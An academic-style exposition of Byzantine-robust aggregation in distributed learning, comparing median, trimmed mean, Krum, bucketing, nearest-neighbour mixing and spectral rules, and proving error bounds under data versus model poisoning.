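The paper's tests used handwritten digits, with 5 of 20 workers poisoned. When the attackers sent the honest average reversed and multiplied by nine, the model trained with the truncated rule reached 96.3% accuracy and the one trained with the Huber loss reached 32.3%. Under the mimic attack, in which attackers copy an honest worker, the Huber loss did slightly better, with 96.5% against 95.5%. Ignoring distant vectors helped when the attackers sent them, but the worst-case coefficient does not reflect this difference.

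### Why the median's coefficient does not shrink

Suppose one of 101 workers is poisoned. Fifty honest workers send −1 and the other fifty send 1, so the honest average is 0 and the variance is 1. If the poisoned worker also sends 1, the median of all 101 numbers is 1. Its squared distance from the honest average equals the variance, so κ for the median is at least 1. The lower bound on κ for any rule with one poisoned worker among 101 is 1/99.

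The same happens with one attacker among a million and one workers. The median follows the majority, and when the honest workers are evenly split, a single vote decides which half that is. Krum and the geometric median also return 1 here. Allouah and colleagues use this arrangement to prove that the coefficients of all three rules never fall below 1/3, however small the poisoned share. (The constant is 1 when the number of honest workers is even.)

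The trimmed mean drops one −1 and one 1, then averages the remaining 49 copies of −1 and 50 copies of 1, which gives 1/99. It keeps nearly all the honest values, so a single value has little effect.

This weakness of the median persists through training. If each worker holds its number x and uses the loss ½(θ − x)², gradient descent with the median ends at θ = 1, where the excess loss is 0.5. With the trimmed mean, it ends at about θ = 0.01, where the excess loss is 0.00005. Even in the worst arrangement of 101 workers with this variance, the trimmed mean's excess loss is only about 0.005.

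### First repair: bucketing

The median fails in this example because the individual votes are so far apart. Karimireddy and colleagues bring the inputs closer together before they apply an aggregation rule. Their procedure, called bucketing, has four steps in each round.

1. The server shuffles the n vectors at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors each.
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
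4. It applies the median, the geometric median or Krum to the n/s averages.

Averaging honest vectors in random buckets of s divides their expected variance by s. But one poisoned vector corrupts its whole bucket, so the share of bad inputs can also rise by a factor of s. With two attackers among 100 workers and buckets of ten, at most two of the ten averages are bad, and the variance among the others is about a tenth of what it was.

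The server therefore uses the largest safe bucket size, which is about δ_max/δ, where δ is the poisoned share and δ_max is the largest share of bad inputs the rule tolerates. Averaging within the buckets reduces the variance by that factor, so an error that was a constant times the variance becomes one of order δ times the original variance.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that Krum reaches this order for poisoned shares below one quarter and the geometric median for shares below one half. Their bound for the coordinate-wise median has an extra factor of d, the number of parameters, which they suspected was an artifact of their analysis. In support of this, Allouah and colleagues later showed that the median has a coefficient without d, because the inequality for single numbers holds in each coordinate and can be summed over all of them.

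These bounds use the distances between pairs of honest vectors instead of the variance. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) gives the conversion, which loosens the bounds by a factor of about two. The bounds hold on average over the shuffles, but in an unlucky round, each bucket may contain s identical vectors. The bucket averages are then as far apart as the original vectors, and the attacker can do the most damage in those rounds.

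Bucketing also stops working when many workers are poisoned, because even with pairs, the smallest useful buckets, a quarter of the workers can spoil half of the buckets. Wang and colleagues observed this limit in experiments with 20 workers. Every rule they combined with bucketing failed once more than four workers were poisoned, while the same rules without bucketing withstood at least six.

### Second repair: nearest-neighbour mixing

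Allouah and colleagues obtain a similar reduction without randomness. For each vector xᵢ, the server finds the n − f vectors closest to it, including xᵢ itself, and replaces xᵢ with their average yᵢ. It then applies the aggregation rule to y₁, …, yₙ. The number of inputs stays the same, so the share of bad ones does not rise.

Mixing replaces each of the 101 workers' vectors with the average of its 100 nearest neighbours. For a worker at −1, these are all fifty −1s and fifty of the 1s, which average to 0. For a worker at 1, they are all fifty-one 1s and forty-nine of the −1s, which average to 0.02. The median of the mixed vectors is 0.02 instead of 1, so its squared error falls from 1 to 0.0004.

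The proof compares two groups of n − f vectors, the honest group and the neighbours of an honest worker i. There are only n vectors in total, so each group has at most f members that the other lacks. A poisoned vector can displace an honest one from the neighbourhood only if it lies at least as close to xᵢ. It follows that the squared distance between yᵢ and the honest average is at most 4f/(n − f) times the average squared distance from xᵢ to the honest vectors. Averaged over all honest workers i, that last quantity is twice the honest variance. The mixed vectors of the honest workers therefore lie, on average, within a squared distance of

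(8f/(n − f)) · V

of the honest average, where V is the honest variance before mixing. This covers both the spread that remains among the mixed vectors and any shift of their average. A rule with coefficient κ adds its own error on the mixed vectors, and the combination has a coefficient of at most

κ′ = (8f/(n − f)) · (κ + 1).

If κ is bounded by a constant, κ′ is of order f/n. Mixing thus makes the median, the geometric median and Krum order-optimal, provided that n ≥ (2 + ν)f for some fixed ν > 0. The trimmed mean is order-optimal without mixing. Mixing is still the standard way to reach the optimal order in the literature, for example in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026).

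However, the constants matter for small systems. Mixing lowers the median's proven coefficient from 4.08 to 0.41 with one attacker among 100 workers, but raises it from 7.11 to 16.2 with two among ten. Wang and colleagues give the condition for an improvement as δ < κ/(8 + 9κ), where δ is the share of poisoned workers and κ is the coefficient before mixing. No rule can meet this condition once one ninth of the workers are poisoned. For the trimmed mean, mixing worsens the proven coefficient at every share of poisoned workers. Since the trimmed mean already reaches the limit, no preparatory step could lower its true coefficient.

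### Mixing helps more than its coefficient suggests

Allouah and colleagues compared the rules on handwritten digits, with 4 of 17 workers poisoned and very different data on each worker. Without attackers, plain averaging reached 98.0% accuracy. The table shows each method's accuracy under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
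| Geometric median | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |
| Median | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |

Here 24% of the workers are poisoned, more than twice the share at which mixing stops improving the proven coefficients. Mixing still raises the accuracy of every rule, and it raises the trimmed mean's accuracy by more than 50 points. Allouah and colleagues note that their worst-case analysis does not explain this gain and suggest that an average-case analysis might. Each figure is the highest accuracy reached at any point in training, averaged over five runs, so the figures somewhat overstate the accuracy of all the methods.

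The trimmed mean alone did worse than the geometric median alone, although its coefficient κ is far better. The two rules have different worst-case inputs, and κ is the worst ratio over all possible sets of vectors, while an experiment tests only the sets that particular attackers and data produce. A low κ limits the damage in terms of ζ², but where honest workers hold very different data, ζ² may be so large that even the best possible guarantee allows a useless model.

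The results for bucketing match its theory more closely. With 4 of 17 workers poisoned, the server can group workers only in pairs, and the attackers can spoil four of the nine buckets. The trimmed mean then drops the four largest and four smallest of the nine bucket averages, which leaves only the median, so bucketing gives the same accuracy with either rule.

In tests by Wang and colleagues with 30% of workers poisoned, mixing helped at moderate heterogeneity but failed when nearly all the data was sorted by label. They attribute the failure to some honest workers' vectors being so far from other honest vectors that their nearest neighbours include poisoned ones.

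### When the number of parameters matters

None of the coefficients so far contains d, the number of parameters, because the total variance V is a sum over all d coordinates and already grows with d. A stricter measure is the largest variance in any single direction. The variance along a unit vector u is the average of (u·(xᵢ − m))² over the honest vectors xᵢ, where m is their average. Its maximum over all directions is the largest eigenvalue λ of their covariance matrix. V is at least λ and at most dλ.

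*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) uses λ in place of V in the definition of (f, κ)-robustness. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) adopts the same definition and the limit κ ≥ f/(n − 2f). This limit still holds with λ because the proof with 0s and 1s uses only one direction, in which λ and V are equal. So for every rule, in any dimension, there are inputs on which the squared error is at least f/(n − 2f) times λ.

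Rules that treat each coordinate separately can fall far short of this limit. Suppose 100 honest workers train a model with 100 parameters, and each worker's gradient is 10 in a coordinate of its own and 0 in the others. The honest average is 0.1 in every coordinate. The largest variance in any direction is 1, while the total variance is 99. One attacker joins them and sends only 0s.

In every coordinate, the server now receives one 10 and one hundred 0s, so the trimmed mean and the median both return 0. Each coordinate is off by only 0.1, but the squared errors across all 100 coordinates add up to 1. This is 1/99 of the total variance, which is exactly the limit the trimmed mean guarantees. If the limit is instead 1/99 of the largest variance in any one direction, the error is 99 times the limit.

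Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging is a rule designed for the stricter measure. It considers every group of n − f vectors, computes the largest eigenvalue of each group's covariance matrix, and returns the average of the group for which this is smallest. In the example, every group of 100 vectors has a largest eigenvalue of 1. If the rule leaves out the attacker, its answer is exact. If it leaves out an honest worker, it misses the honest average by 0.1 in one coordinate, and the squared error is 0.01. In general, its coefficient is of order

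(f/(n − f)) · (1 + f/(n − 2f))²,

which contains no d and is of order f/n unless the poisoned share is close to one half.

The trimmed mean is therefore optimal if one knows only the total variance of the honest gradients, but not if one also knows that their disagreement is spread thinly over many directions. This matters for training because λ then replaces ζ² in the guarantee κζ²/(2μ).

Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025) say in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* that the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median lose a factor of order √d in distance from the honest average. They note that d typically exceeds 2³⁰ in modern networks, and at that size √d is about 33,000. The loss must be far smaller when there are few workers, because the deviations of n − f vectors from their own average span at most n − f − 1 directions. The total variance is therefore at most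 (n − f − 1)·λ, regardless of the number of parameters. With 5 of 20 workers poisoned, the squared error grows by a factor of at most 14 and the distance by a factor of less than 4. The full factor of √d arises only when the server aggregates at least about as many vectors as the model has parameters.

### The computing cost of spectral rules

Spectral rules, which are based on eigenvalues, take longer to run. The median takes time of order nd, which is the time needed to read the vectors, and the trimmed mean takes only slightly longer. Mixing and Krum take time of order n²d because the server has to compare every pair of vectors.

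Smallest-maximum-eigenvalue averaging must examine every group of n − f workers. There are 45 such groups for ten workers with two attackers, 53,130 for 25 workers with five, and about 17 trillion for 100 workers with ten. The rule is useful in proofs and small systems.

Filtering avoids this search. The server finds the direction in which all n vectors vary most, removes the vectors that lie too far out along it, and repeats with the rest. According to Lee and colleagues, earlier filters of this kind take time at least on the order of nd². For d = 2³⁰, d² alone is about 10¹⁸. When there are far fewer workers than parameters, the server can avoid the d × d covariance matrix and find its largest eigenvalue from an n × n table of inner products. The server also has to compute the threshold for "too far" from the variance of honest gradients.

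Lee and colleagues remove both obstacles with a rule called RandEigen. It estimates the main direction with a fast randomised method and stops when the largest variance no longer changes much, so it needs no threshold. Its running time is of order nd up to logarithmic factors. In their tests, it was about 15 times faster than the earlier filter for vectors of length 1,000 and more than 300 times faster for lengths above 8,000. With no attackers, it lowered accuracy by at most two percentage points.

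The theorem for RandEigen assumes that fewer than one twelfth of the vectors are poisoned, which allows at most two of 25 workers, although the rule also worked in experiments with 20% poisoned. The theorem also assumes that leaving out a small part of the honest vectors barely changes their average. Under these assumptions, the rule's output is within a constant times √λ of the honest average, up to logarithmic factors. This bound does not depend on d, but it does not shrink as the poisoned share falls, so it does not by itself prove a coefficient of order f/n.

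## Is the best achievable error smaller when attackers can only corrupt data?

The coefficients of the aggregation rules hold against attackers who can send any vector, but many practitioners doubt that such attackers exist. These attackers would have to replace the training program on a worker's machine, and the worst attacker in the theory also knows what every other worker sends. Corrupting data is much easier, since anyone with a phone can type nonsense into its keyboard. If a server could guarantee a much smaller error against corrupt data alone, defending against arbitrary vectors would sacrifice accuracy unnecessarily.

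### The case against arbitrary messages

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, argue that research on federated learning assumes implausibly strong attackers. Google's keyboard app has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need to control 250 million phones to make up 25% of the workers. They also consider model poisoning unlikely among banks or hospitals that train a model together, because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their software.

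Defences can also reduce accuracy, by an amount that depends heavily on the rule. The same paper compares rules on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with 1,000 workers that hold different data. The trimmed mean matched the mean's accuracy of 86.6%, while the median reached 84.2% and Krum only 46.9%.

In experiments with the plain mean, model poisoning, where attackers send arbitrary vectors, did far more damage than data poisoning. On a dataset of handwritten characters, data poisoning by 0.1% of the workers lowered accuracy from 83.4% to 81.4%. Model poisoning by a tenth as many workers (0.01%) lowered it to 73.4%, a drop five times as large. With robust rules, however, even 1% of poisoned workers lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings, regardless of the attack.

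These experiments test particular attacks on particular rules, so they don't show whether the two kinds of attacker still differ when the server uses the best possible method and the attacker responds with the most damaging attack.

### One lower bound and one upper bound for both attackers

Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) ask whether defending against model poisoning is overkill if only data poisoning occurs. They answer no for smooth losses that satisfy the PL condition, with heterogeneity bounded by ζ² and gradient noise by σ².

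Their Theorem 1 gives a lower bound under data poisoning. In each round, every worker draws a data point, computes its gradient and sends a message based on its gradients so far. A poisoned worker runs the same program but draws its data from a distribution that the attacker chose. Whatever program the workers run and whatever the server does with their messages, the smallest excess loss that a method can guarantee is at least of order

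(f/n) · ζ²/μ.

The proof is the two-situation argument with eight 0s and two 2s. It applies to this weaker attacker because the poisoned workers in it only hold wrong numbers. They need no information about what the other workers send, they don't have to change their behaviour during training, and every vector they send is the correct gradient of their data.

Theorem 2 gives an upper bound under model poisoning. Each honest worker sends its momentum, poisoned workers send anything they like, and the server applies the trimmed mean. With suitable step sizes and enough rounds, the excess loss approaches a level of at most

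9λζ²/(2μ), with λ = (6f/(n − 2f))·(1 + f/(n − 2f)).

This is again of order (f/n)·ζ²/μ, provided that the poisoned share stays clear of one half. (Taken literally, the lemma at the end of the proof gives a constant of 27/2 instead of 9/2. Applying it only to the part of the error above its final level recovers 9/2.)

Now let E_data be the smallest residual error that any method can guarantee against data poisoning, and let E_model be the same quantity for model poisoning. Then

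bound of Theorem 1 ≤ E_data ≤ E_model ≤ bound of Theorem 2.

The middle inequality, E_data ≤ E_model, holds because a method that withstands arbitrary vectors also withstands the gradients of corrupt data. The outer bounds have the same order, so E_data and E_model do too. A lower bound for model poisoning and an upper bound for data poisoning would not have been enough, because E_model could still have been far larger than E_data.

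Designing a method for data poisoning alone therefore improves the server's worst-case guarantee by at most a constant factor. This answers the part of the objection about all-knowing attackers who send arbitrary messages, but not the part about how many attackers there are. If one worker in a thousand is poisoned, the unavoidable error is only about a thousandth of ζ²/μ, and a simple defence may well be good enough.

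### What "the same order" hides

The upper and lower bounds differ by a large constant factor. For ten workers with two poisoned, μ = 2 and ζ = 1, λ is 8/3, and the upper bound is 9·(8/3)/(2·2) = 6. The lower bound, with the constant printed in the paper, is 0.03125. Dividing the first by the second gives a factor of 192. Correcting the curvature of the loss in the lower bound halves that bound and doubles the factor to 384. Based on the two theorems alone, data poisoning could still be hundreds of times less harmful than model poisoning.

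It isn't, at least when workers compute exact gradients, because nearly all of this factor comes from loose proofs. The theorem uses 8/3 for the trimmed mean's coefficient, but the smallest valid value is 1/3, which accounts for a factor of 8. Another factor of 9 comes from the analysis of momentum and noisy gradients, and is absent from the guarantee for plain gradient descent with exact gradients, κζ²/(2μ). Removing both factors reduces the upper bound from 6 to 6/72, or about 0.083.

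The lower bound increases to match it. In the harsher arrangement of ten workers, where the outer numbers lie on both sides of 0 and use the whole heterogeneity allowance, no method can guarantee an excess loss below 0.083. Here too, the poisoned workers only hold wrong numbers, so the bound applies to data poisoning.

| Bound on the excess loss (2 of 10 poisoned, μ = 2, ζ = 1) | Attacker | Value |
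|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1, as printed | Data poisoning | at least 0.031 |
| Theorem 1, with the curvature corrected | Data poisoning | at least 0.016 |
| Harsher arrangement | Data poisoning | at least 0.083 |
| Trimmed mean with exact gradients | Model poisoning | at most 0.083 |
| Theorem 2 | Model poisoning | at most 6 |

The same calculation works for any number of workers. With exact gradients and B = 0, both E_data and E_model equal

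(f/(n − 2f)) · ζ²/(2μ).

Over all smooth PL losses with a given ζ² and μ, the best achievable residual error is the same whether attackers can send arbitrary vectors or only corrupt data.

This equality concerns guarantees, which must cover the worst problem in the class. That problem uses a squared loss, which lets an attacker produce almost any gradient by choosing a suitable false number. Attackers may be more limited in real tasks. Image pixels have a limited range of values, and someone who can change only the labels may not be able to produce a large gradient. The lower bound does not carry over to attackers with such restrictions.

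### When every worker holds some bad data

So far, each worker's data has been either entirely correct or entirely under the attacker's control. In practice, every worker may have a few bad records, for example because people occasionally mislabel images.

An aggregation rule at the server cannot repair this kind of damage. Suppose each of ten workers has 99 data points at 0 and one false point at 1,000, with the loss ½(θ − x)². Each worker's data averages 10, so all ten send the gradient θ − 10. The server receives ten identical gradients, and any sensible rule leads it to θ = 10 instead of 0.

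Farhadkhani and colleagues analyse a combination of both kinds of damage. Each worker has m data points. Up to f workers have entirely corrupt data, and each of the others has up to b corrupt points among its m. The target is the average loss over the clean points of those other workers. They prove that the best achievable excess loss is of order

(f/n) · ζ²/μ + (b/m) · σ²/μ.

The first term is the familiar one. The second contains the gradient noise σ², measured over a worker's clean data points. Longer training averages this noise out when all the data is clean, but the term remains here because the corrupt points stay in the dataset and a worker cannot distinguish them from unusual clean points.

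The lower bound for the second term comes from the same two-situation argument, applied within a single dataset. Suppose every worker has the same ten data points, eight 0s and two 2s. Two of the ten points are false, either both 2s or two of the 0s. Because the workers' data are identical, ζ = 0 and adding workers provides no new information. With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the bound as printed is again 0.03125.

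A trimmed mean at two levels attains the order of both terms. One round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model to all workers.
2. Each worker computes a separate gradient for each of its m data points.
3. The worker combines these m gradients with a trimmed mean that drops b values at each end, and sends the result.
4. The server applies its usual trimmed mean to the workers' messages and takes a step of size 1/L.

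With b = 1, each worker in the example drops the gradient θ − 1,000 and one of the 99 gradients equal to θ. It then sends θ, and training ends at the right answer. This local step works only if the worker runs the correct program, which a worker with a few bad records still does. Entirely corrupt workers may send arbitrary vectors, since the server's trimming limits their effect.

The proof follows the error through both levels. Let λ′ be the formula for λ with b and m in place of f and n. The local trimming leaves each worker with a squared error of at most λ′σ². These errors also make the honest workers' messages differ more from each other, with a variance of up to 3ζ² + 3λ′σ², and the server's trimming multiplies this variance by λ. The final excess loss is at most

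(3λζ² + λ′σ² + 3λλ′σ²)/μ.

The last term contains the product of both corrupt shares, so it does not change the order.

A numerical example shows when corruption does more damage spread across all workers than concentrated on a few. Suppose 100 workers hold 1,000 data points each, μ = 1, and an attacker can corrupt 5,000 of the 100,000 points. The attacker can corrupt all the data of five workers or 50 points on every worker. The table gives the two terms without their constants.

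| Where the corrupt points are | ζ² = 4, σ² = 1 | ζ² = 1, σ² = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All the data of 5 workers | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 50 points on each of 100 workers | 0.05 | 0.20 |

Farhadkhani and colleagues conclude that entirely corrupt workers are more harmful when workers hold very different data, as in the first column. By the same formula, they are less harmful when the data varies more within workers than between them. The comparison ignores constants, so it is reliable only when ζ² and σ² are far apart.

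The two ways of splitting −1s and +1s among the workers show why. If each worker holds an even mix, the server can ignore the five corrupt workers, but a worker cannot tell which of its own points are false. If each worker holds only one kind of number, it can easily discard a few false points, but the server cannot tell which of the disagreeing workers are honest.

The two-level method is computationally demanding because each worker needs a separate gradient for every data point in every round, instead of the usual single averaged gradient. With 1,000 points and a model of a million parameters, that is a billion numbers per worker per round. For a single machine (n = 1, f = 0), the method becomes ordinary training with a partly corrupt dataset, and only the second term of the error remains.

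### Turning chosen gradients into data

Another way to compare the attackers is to ask whether a data-poisoning attacker can imitate a model-poisoning attacker directly. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, prove that this is possible in personalised federated learning. In this form of training, each worker i keeps its own local model θᵢ, and a shared global model ρ links them. Training minimises

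Σ [Lᵢ(θᵢ) + w·‖ρ − θᵢ‖²],

where the sum runs over all workers and Lᵢ is the total loss on worker i's data. The second term pulls the local models and the global model towards each other, and the weight w sets the strength of this pull. In each round, the server sends out ρ, each worker updates its local model, and it returns the gradient of the pull with respect to ρ, which is 2w(ρ − θᵢ). A worker thus influences the global model only through its own local model.

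Suppose there are ten workers, w = ½, and each model is one number. Nine honest workers have so much data that their local models stay at 0. The attacker corrupts the tenth worker's data and wants the global model to end at 1. The attacker can imitate a gradient attack in three steps.

1. Find the gradient on which a successful attack would settle. At ρ = 1, each honest worker sends 1 − 0 = 1. Their sum is 9, so the attacker would have to send −9 to hold the global model in place.
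2. Find a local model that produces this gradient. A local model of 10 gives 1 − 10 = −9.
3. Create enough data to make local training return that model. If the loss per data point is ½(θ − x)², then 100 copies of x = 10 bring the local model to about 9.91 and the global model to about 0.99. With more copies, it comes as close to 1 as the attacker likes.

The attacker doesn't need to adapt anything during training. After creating the data, the worker runs the prescribed program honestly.

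The general theorem concerns one poisoned worker and any target for the global model. The worker can steer the model to the target with gradients that converge if and only if some dataset steers it as close to the target as the attacker wants. The theorem requires convex losses, a constant step size and a suitable pull term, such as the squared distance above. It also requires a property the paper calls local PAC* learning, which means that a worker that supplies enough data generated by some model recovers that model to any accuracy with high probability, whatever data the other workers hold. The paper proves this property for linear and logistic regression.

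In an experiment with handwritten digits, ten honest workers held 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted a linear classifier that labels each digit as the next one up, and every 9 as a 0. A set of 2,000 artificial images, equal to 3.3% of the honest total, was enough. These images were not pictures of digits, and some of their pixel values lay outside the valid range. A version of the attack with valid pixel values also worked but needed much more data.

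For linear regression, even a single data point can move the global model to any target. But the point's inputs must grow in proportion to the number of workers, so a simple outlier check could find it. The attacker can avoid that check by using many points of ordinary size, but the number needed grows with the square of the number of workers.

The theorem also extends known impossibility results for gradient attacks to data poisoning. If F of N workers are poisoned, no algorithm can guarantee that the distance between the global model and the average of the honest workers' preferred models is less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two of those preferred models. For two poisoned workers out of ten, this factor is one quarter. The argument is the same as for the limit on κ. With eight workers at 0 and two at 2, the server has to return 0, although the right answer may be 0.5,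 which is a quarter of the way from 0 to 2.

This equivalence is narrower than the paper's title suggests. It concerns the models that a poisoned worker can reach in one family of training systems, while the two 2024 theorems concern the smallest error that any method can guarantee. It also does not imply that those models are easy to reach. When the pull is proportional to the distance instead of its square, each worker's gradient has length at most w, and the paper's gradient attack on the digits failed against this version.

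The theorem also does not bound how much data the attacker may need. Lᵢ is a sum over data points, so a worker with more data can resist the pull of the global model more strongly. In ordinary distributed learning, workers send the average gradient of their data, so once a worker's whole dataset consists of copies of a false point, more copies add no weight. Capping the size of each worker's dataset would restrict the attack even in the personalised setting. Shejwalkar and colleagues found such a cap highly effective against data poisoning in their own experiments.

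Deep neural networks generally do not meet the conditions. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so data cannot uniquely determine the parameters. The argument does apply to training only the last layer of a network, provided the attacker can create inputs that produce the required values at that layer.

### Neural networks and targeted attacks

For full neural networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, 2024) searched for images whose gradients resembled a harmful vector. Training on these images sometimes reduced an image classifier to random guessing. The attacks succeeded less often than attacks that sent the harmful vector directly, even though the attacker knew the current model and created new images at every step. An attacker who has to prepare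 all the false data before training starts faces a harder task.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove their 2024 results only for losses that satisfy the PL condition, but they expect the same conclusion for a wider class. Two results already establish it for the squared gradient norm of the honest average loss. The two-situation argument shows that no method can guarantee a value below order (f/n)·ζ² under data poisoning. Allouah and colleagues prove that the trimmed mean achieves this order under model poisoning for smooth losses, without assuming convexity or the PL condition. The conclusion therefore holds for many non-convex losses, but only in the weaker of the two error measures.

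The 2024 theorems also cover only untargeted attacks, which aim to raise the average loss. Farhadkhani and colleagues leave open whether model poisoning is more useful than data poisoning to targeted attackers, who want the model to fail only on certain inputs.

The first two theorems also assume that honest workers draw fresh data in every round. If workers instead reuse a fixed dataset, the model can fit that dataset better than it fits new data. Boudou and colleagues prove that model poisoning can widen this gap more than any data poisoning can, even for smooth convex losses.

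## What happens when honest workers disagree more as gradients grow?

Every bound so far assumes that the honest workers' disagreement is at most some constant ζ² at every possible model. Least-squares regression can violate this assumption, so in *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah and colleagues let the disagreement grow with the gradient. This weaker assumption lowers the breakdown point. Depending on how fast the disagreement grows, corrupting a quarter or even a tenth of the workers can be enough to rule out any guarantee.

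### A task with no fixed limit

Two honest workers fit a model that predicts y from x as θx, with loss ½(θx − y)². The first worker holds the data point x = 1, y = 0, and the second holds x = 0, y = 1. Their losses are ½θ² and ½, so their gradients are θ and 0. The average gradient is θ/2, and each worker's gradient is |θ|/2 away from it, so the variance is θ²/4. This is 1 at θ = 2 and 10,000 at θ = 200, and it keeps growing with |θ|, so no constant ζ² bounds the variance for every θ.

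The losses ½(θ − x)² in the earlier examples avoid this problem. They all have the same curvature, so their gradients differ by the same amount at every θ. Here, one loss is curved and the other is flat.

The average gradient also grows with θ, and its square is θ²/4 too. The disagreement therefore never exceeds the squared average gradient. Allouah and colleagues use a condition of this kind, which other researchers had already introduced for distributed learning without attackers:

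(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Qᵢ(θ) − ∇Q(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇Q(θ)‖², with the sum over the honest workers only.

G² limits the disagreement where the average gradient is zero, for example at the best model. B sets how fast the disagreement may grow as the average gradient grows. If B = 0, the new condition is the same as the old one with ζ² = G². The two workers above meet the new condition with G = 0 and B² = 1.

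### Why the breakdown point falls

Theorem 1 of the paper concerns honest average losses that are smooth and strongly convex. It states that no method can guarantee a finite excess loss unless

f/n < 1/(2 + B²).

Below that share, every method has an excess loss of at least

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

on some problem that meets the condition. The breakdown point is at most one half for B = 0, one third for B² = 1, one quarter for B² = 2 and one tenth for B² = 8.

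The proof again uses two situations that the server cannot tell apart, but now with three groups of quadratic losses. With ten workers, two of them poisoned, the groups are as follows.

- Workers 1 and 2 have the loss (α/2)(θ − z)², which is lowest at z.
- Workers 3 to 8 have the loss (1/(2K))·θ², which is lowest at 0 and almost flat when K is large.
- Workers 9 and 10 have the loss (α/2)θ², which is also lowest at 0.

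The attacker controls either workers 9 and 10 or workers 1 and 2.

The argument is easiest to follow when the six middle losses are flat and α = 4. If workers 9 and 10 are poisoned, the honest average loss is ½(θ − z)² and the right answer is z. If workers 1 and 2 are poisoned, it is ½θ² and the right answer is 0. Only four of the ten losses depend on θ, and half of those belong to poisoned workers, so the server is in the same position as if five of ten workers were poisoned.

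The new condition holds for every z, with B² = 3 and G = 0. When workers 1 and 2 are honest, they send 4(θ − z) and the six middle workers send 0. The average is θ − z, and the variance is 3(θ − z)², three times the squared average. As with five poisoned workers, the best compromise, z/2, has an excess loss of z²/8, which grows without limit as z increases.

If f honest workers send the same gradient and the other n − 2f honest workers send 0, the variance is (n − 2f)/f times the squared average. Setting this ratio equal to B² gives a poisoned share of f/n = 1/(2 + B²).

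Allouah and colleagues give the middle losses a small curvature of 1/K. The variance can then exceed 3‖∇Q(θ)‖² by up to about 1.5·z²/K, and G² has to cover the excess. This allows z² to grow in proportion to K, and the unavoidable error grows roughly in proportion too. At or above the breakdown point, K has no upper limit, so the error is unbounded.

### The error below the breakdown point

When B² is below 3, the middle losses of the ten workers must have some curvature, or the disagreement would grow too fast. For B² = 2 and G = μ = 1, the proof uses α = 3, K = 3 and z = 4/3. If workers 1 and 2 are honest, they send 3θ − 4, the middle workers send θ/3, and the average gradient is θ − 1, so the minimizer is θ = 1. If workers 1 and 2 are poisoned, the minimizer is θ = 0. The midpoint, θ = 1/2, has an excess loss of 0.125 in both cases.

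The same construction for other values of B² gives the following table. The outer workers are 1, 2, 9 and 10.

| B² | f/(n − (2 + B²)f) | Curvature of outer losses | Curvature of middle losses | Distance between the right answers | Excess loss at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2.9 | 10 | 3.9 | 0.033 | 3.16 | 1.25 |
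| 3 | no finite value | 4 | 0 | unlimited | unlimited |

The first row is the bound for a fixed ζ² = 1. Raising B² from 0 to 2 triples the error, and raising it further to 2.9 multiplies the error by another factor of ten. The growth rate matters most when the poisoned share is close to the breakdown point.

The honest average loss has curvature 1 in every row, in both situations, so on its own it would be as easy to minimise as any loss. The difficulty comes from how unevenly the curvature is spread across the workers.

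### What gradient descent can guarantee

Suppose that the server uses a rule with robustness coefficient κ and that honest workers send exact gradients. The squared error of the rule's output in each round is at most

κG² + κB²·‖∇Q(θ)‖².

The second term is new. If κB² is 1 or more, the error may be as large as the gradient itself and cancel it, so the server might not move at all. If κB² is below 1, each step still makes progress while the gradient is large. For a smooth loss that satisfies the PL condition, the excess loss settles at or below

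κG²/(2μ(1 − κB²)).

A general coefficient cannot give a guarantee of a better order, as Ruan and colleagues later proved.

With the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the requirement κB² < 1 becomes f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the guarantee becomes

(1/(2μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

Both would then match Theorem 1, apart from a factor of 4 in the error. In 2023, however, Allouah and colleagues knew of no rule that reached the limit on κ. The best proven coefficients were larger by a constant factor. That factor does not change the order of the error when the poisoned share is small, but it lowers the share at which κB² reaches 1. They therefore claimed that the error was of optimal order, but only up to a poisoned share below the breakdown point.

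*From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx, 2026) still describes 1/(2 + B²) only as an upper bound on the achievable breakdown point. The paper proves a coefficient of 2f/(n − 3f) for a version of centred clipping, so this version tolerates any poisoned share below 1/(3 + 2B²). The next table compares the tolerated shares for B² = 2.

| Rule and coefficient | Guarantee holds for shares below |
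|---|---|
| Median after nearest-neighbour mixing, proven coefficient | 1.2% |
| Trimmed mean, coefficient proven in 2023 | 6.7% |
| Centred clipping, coefficient of Gaucher and colleagues | 14.3% |
| Trimmed mean, smallest valid coefficient | 25% |
| Limit for any method | 25% |

The trimmed mean closes the gap because its smallest valid coefficient is exactly f/(n − 2f), as calculated earlier. With exact gradients, it has a finite guarantee whenever the poisoned share is below 1/(2 + B²). When B² = 2, it withstands two poisoned workers among ten, but the 2023 coefficient would not cover even one.

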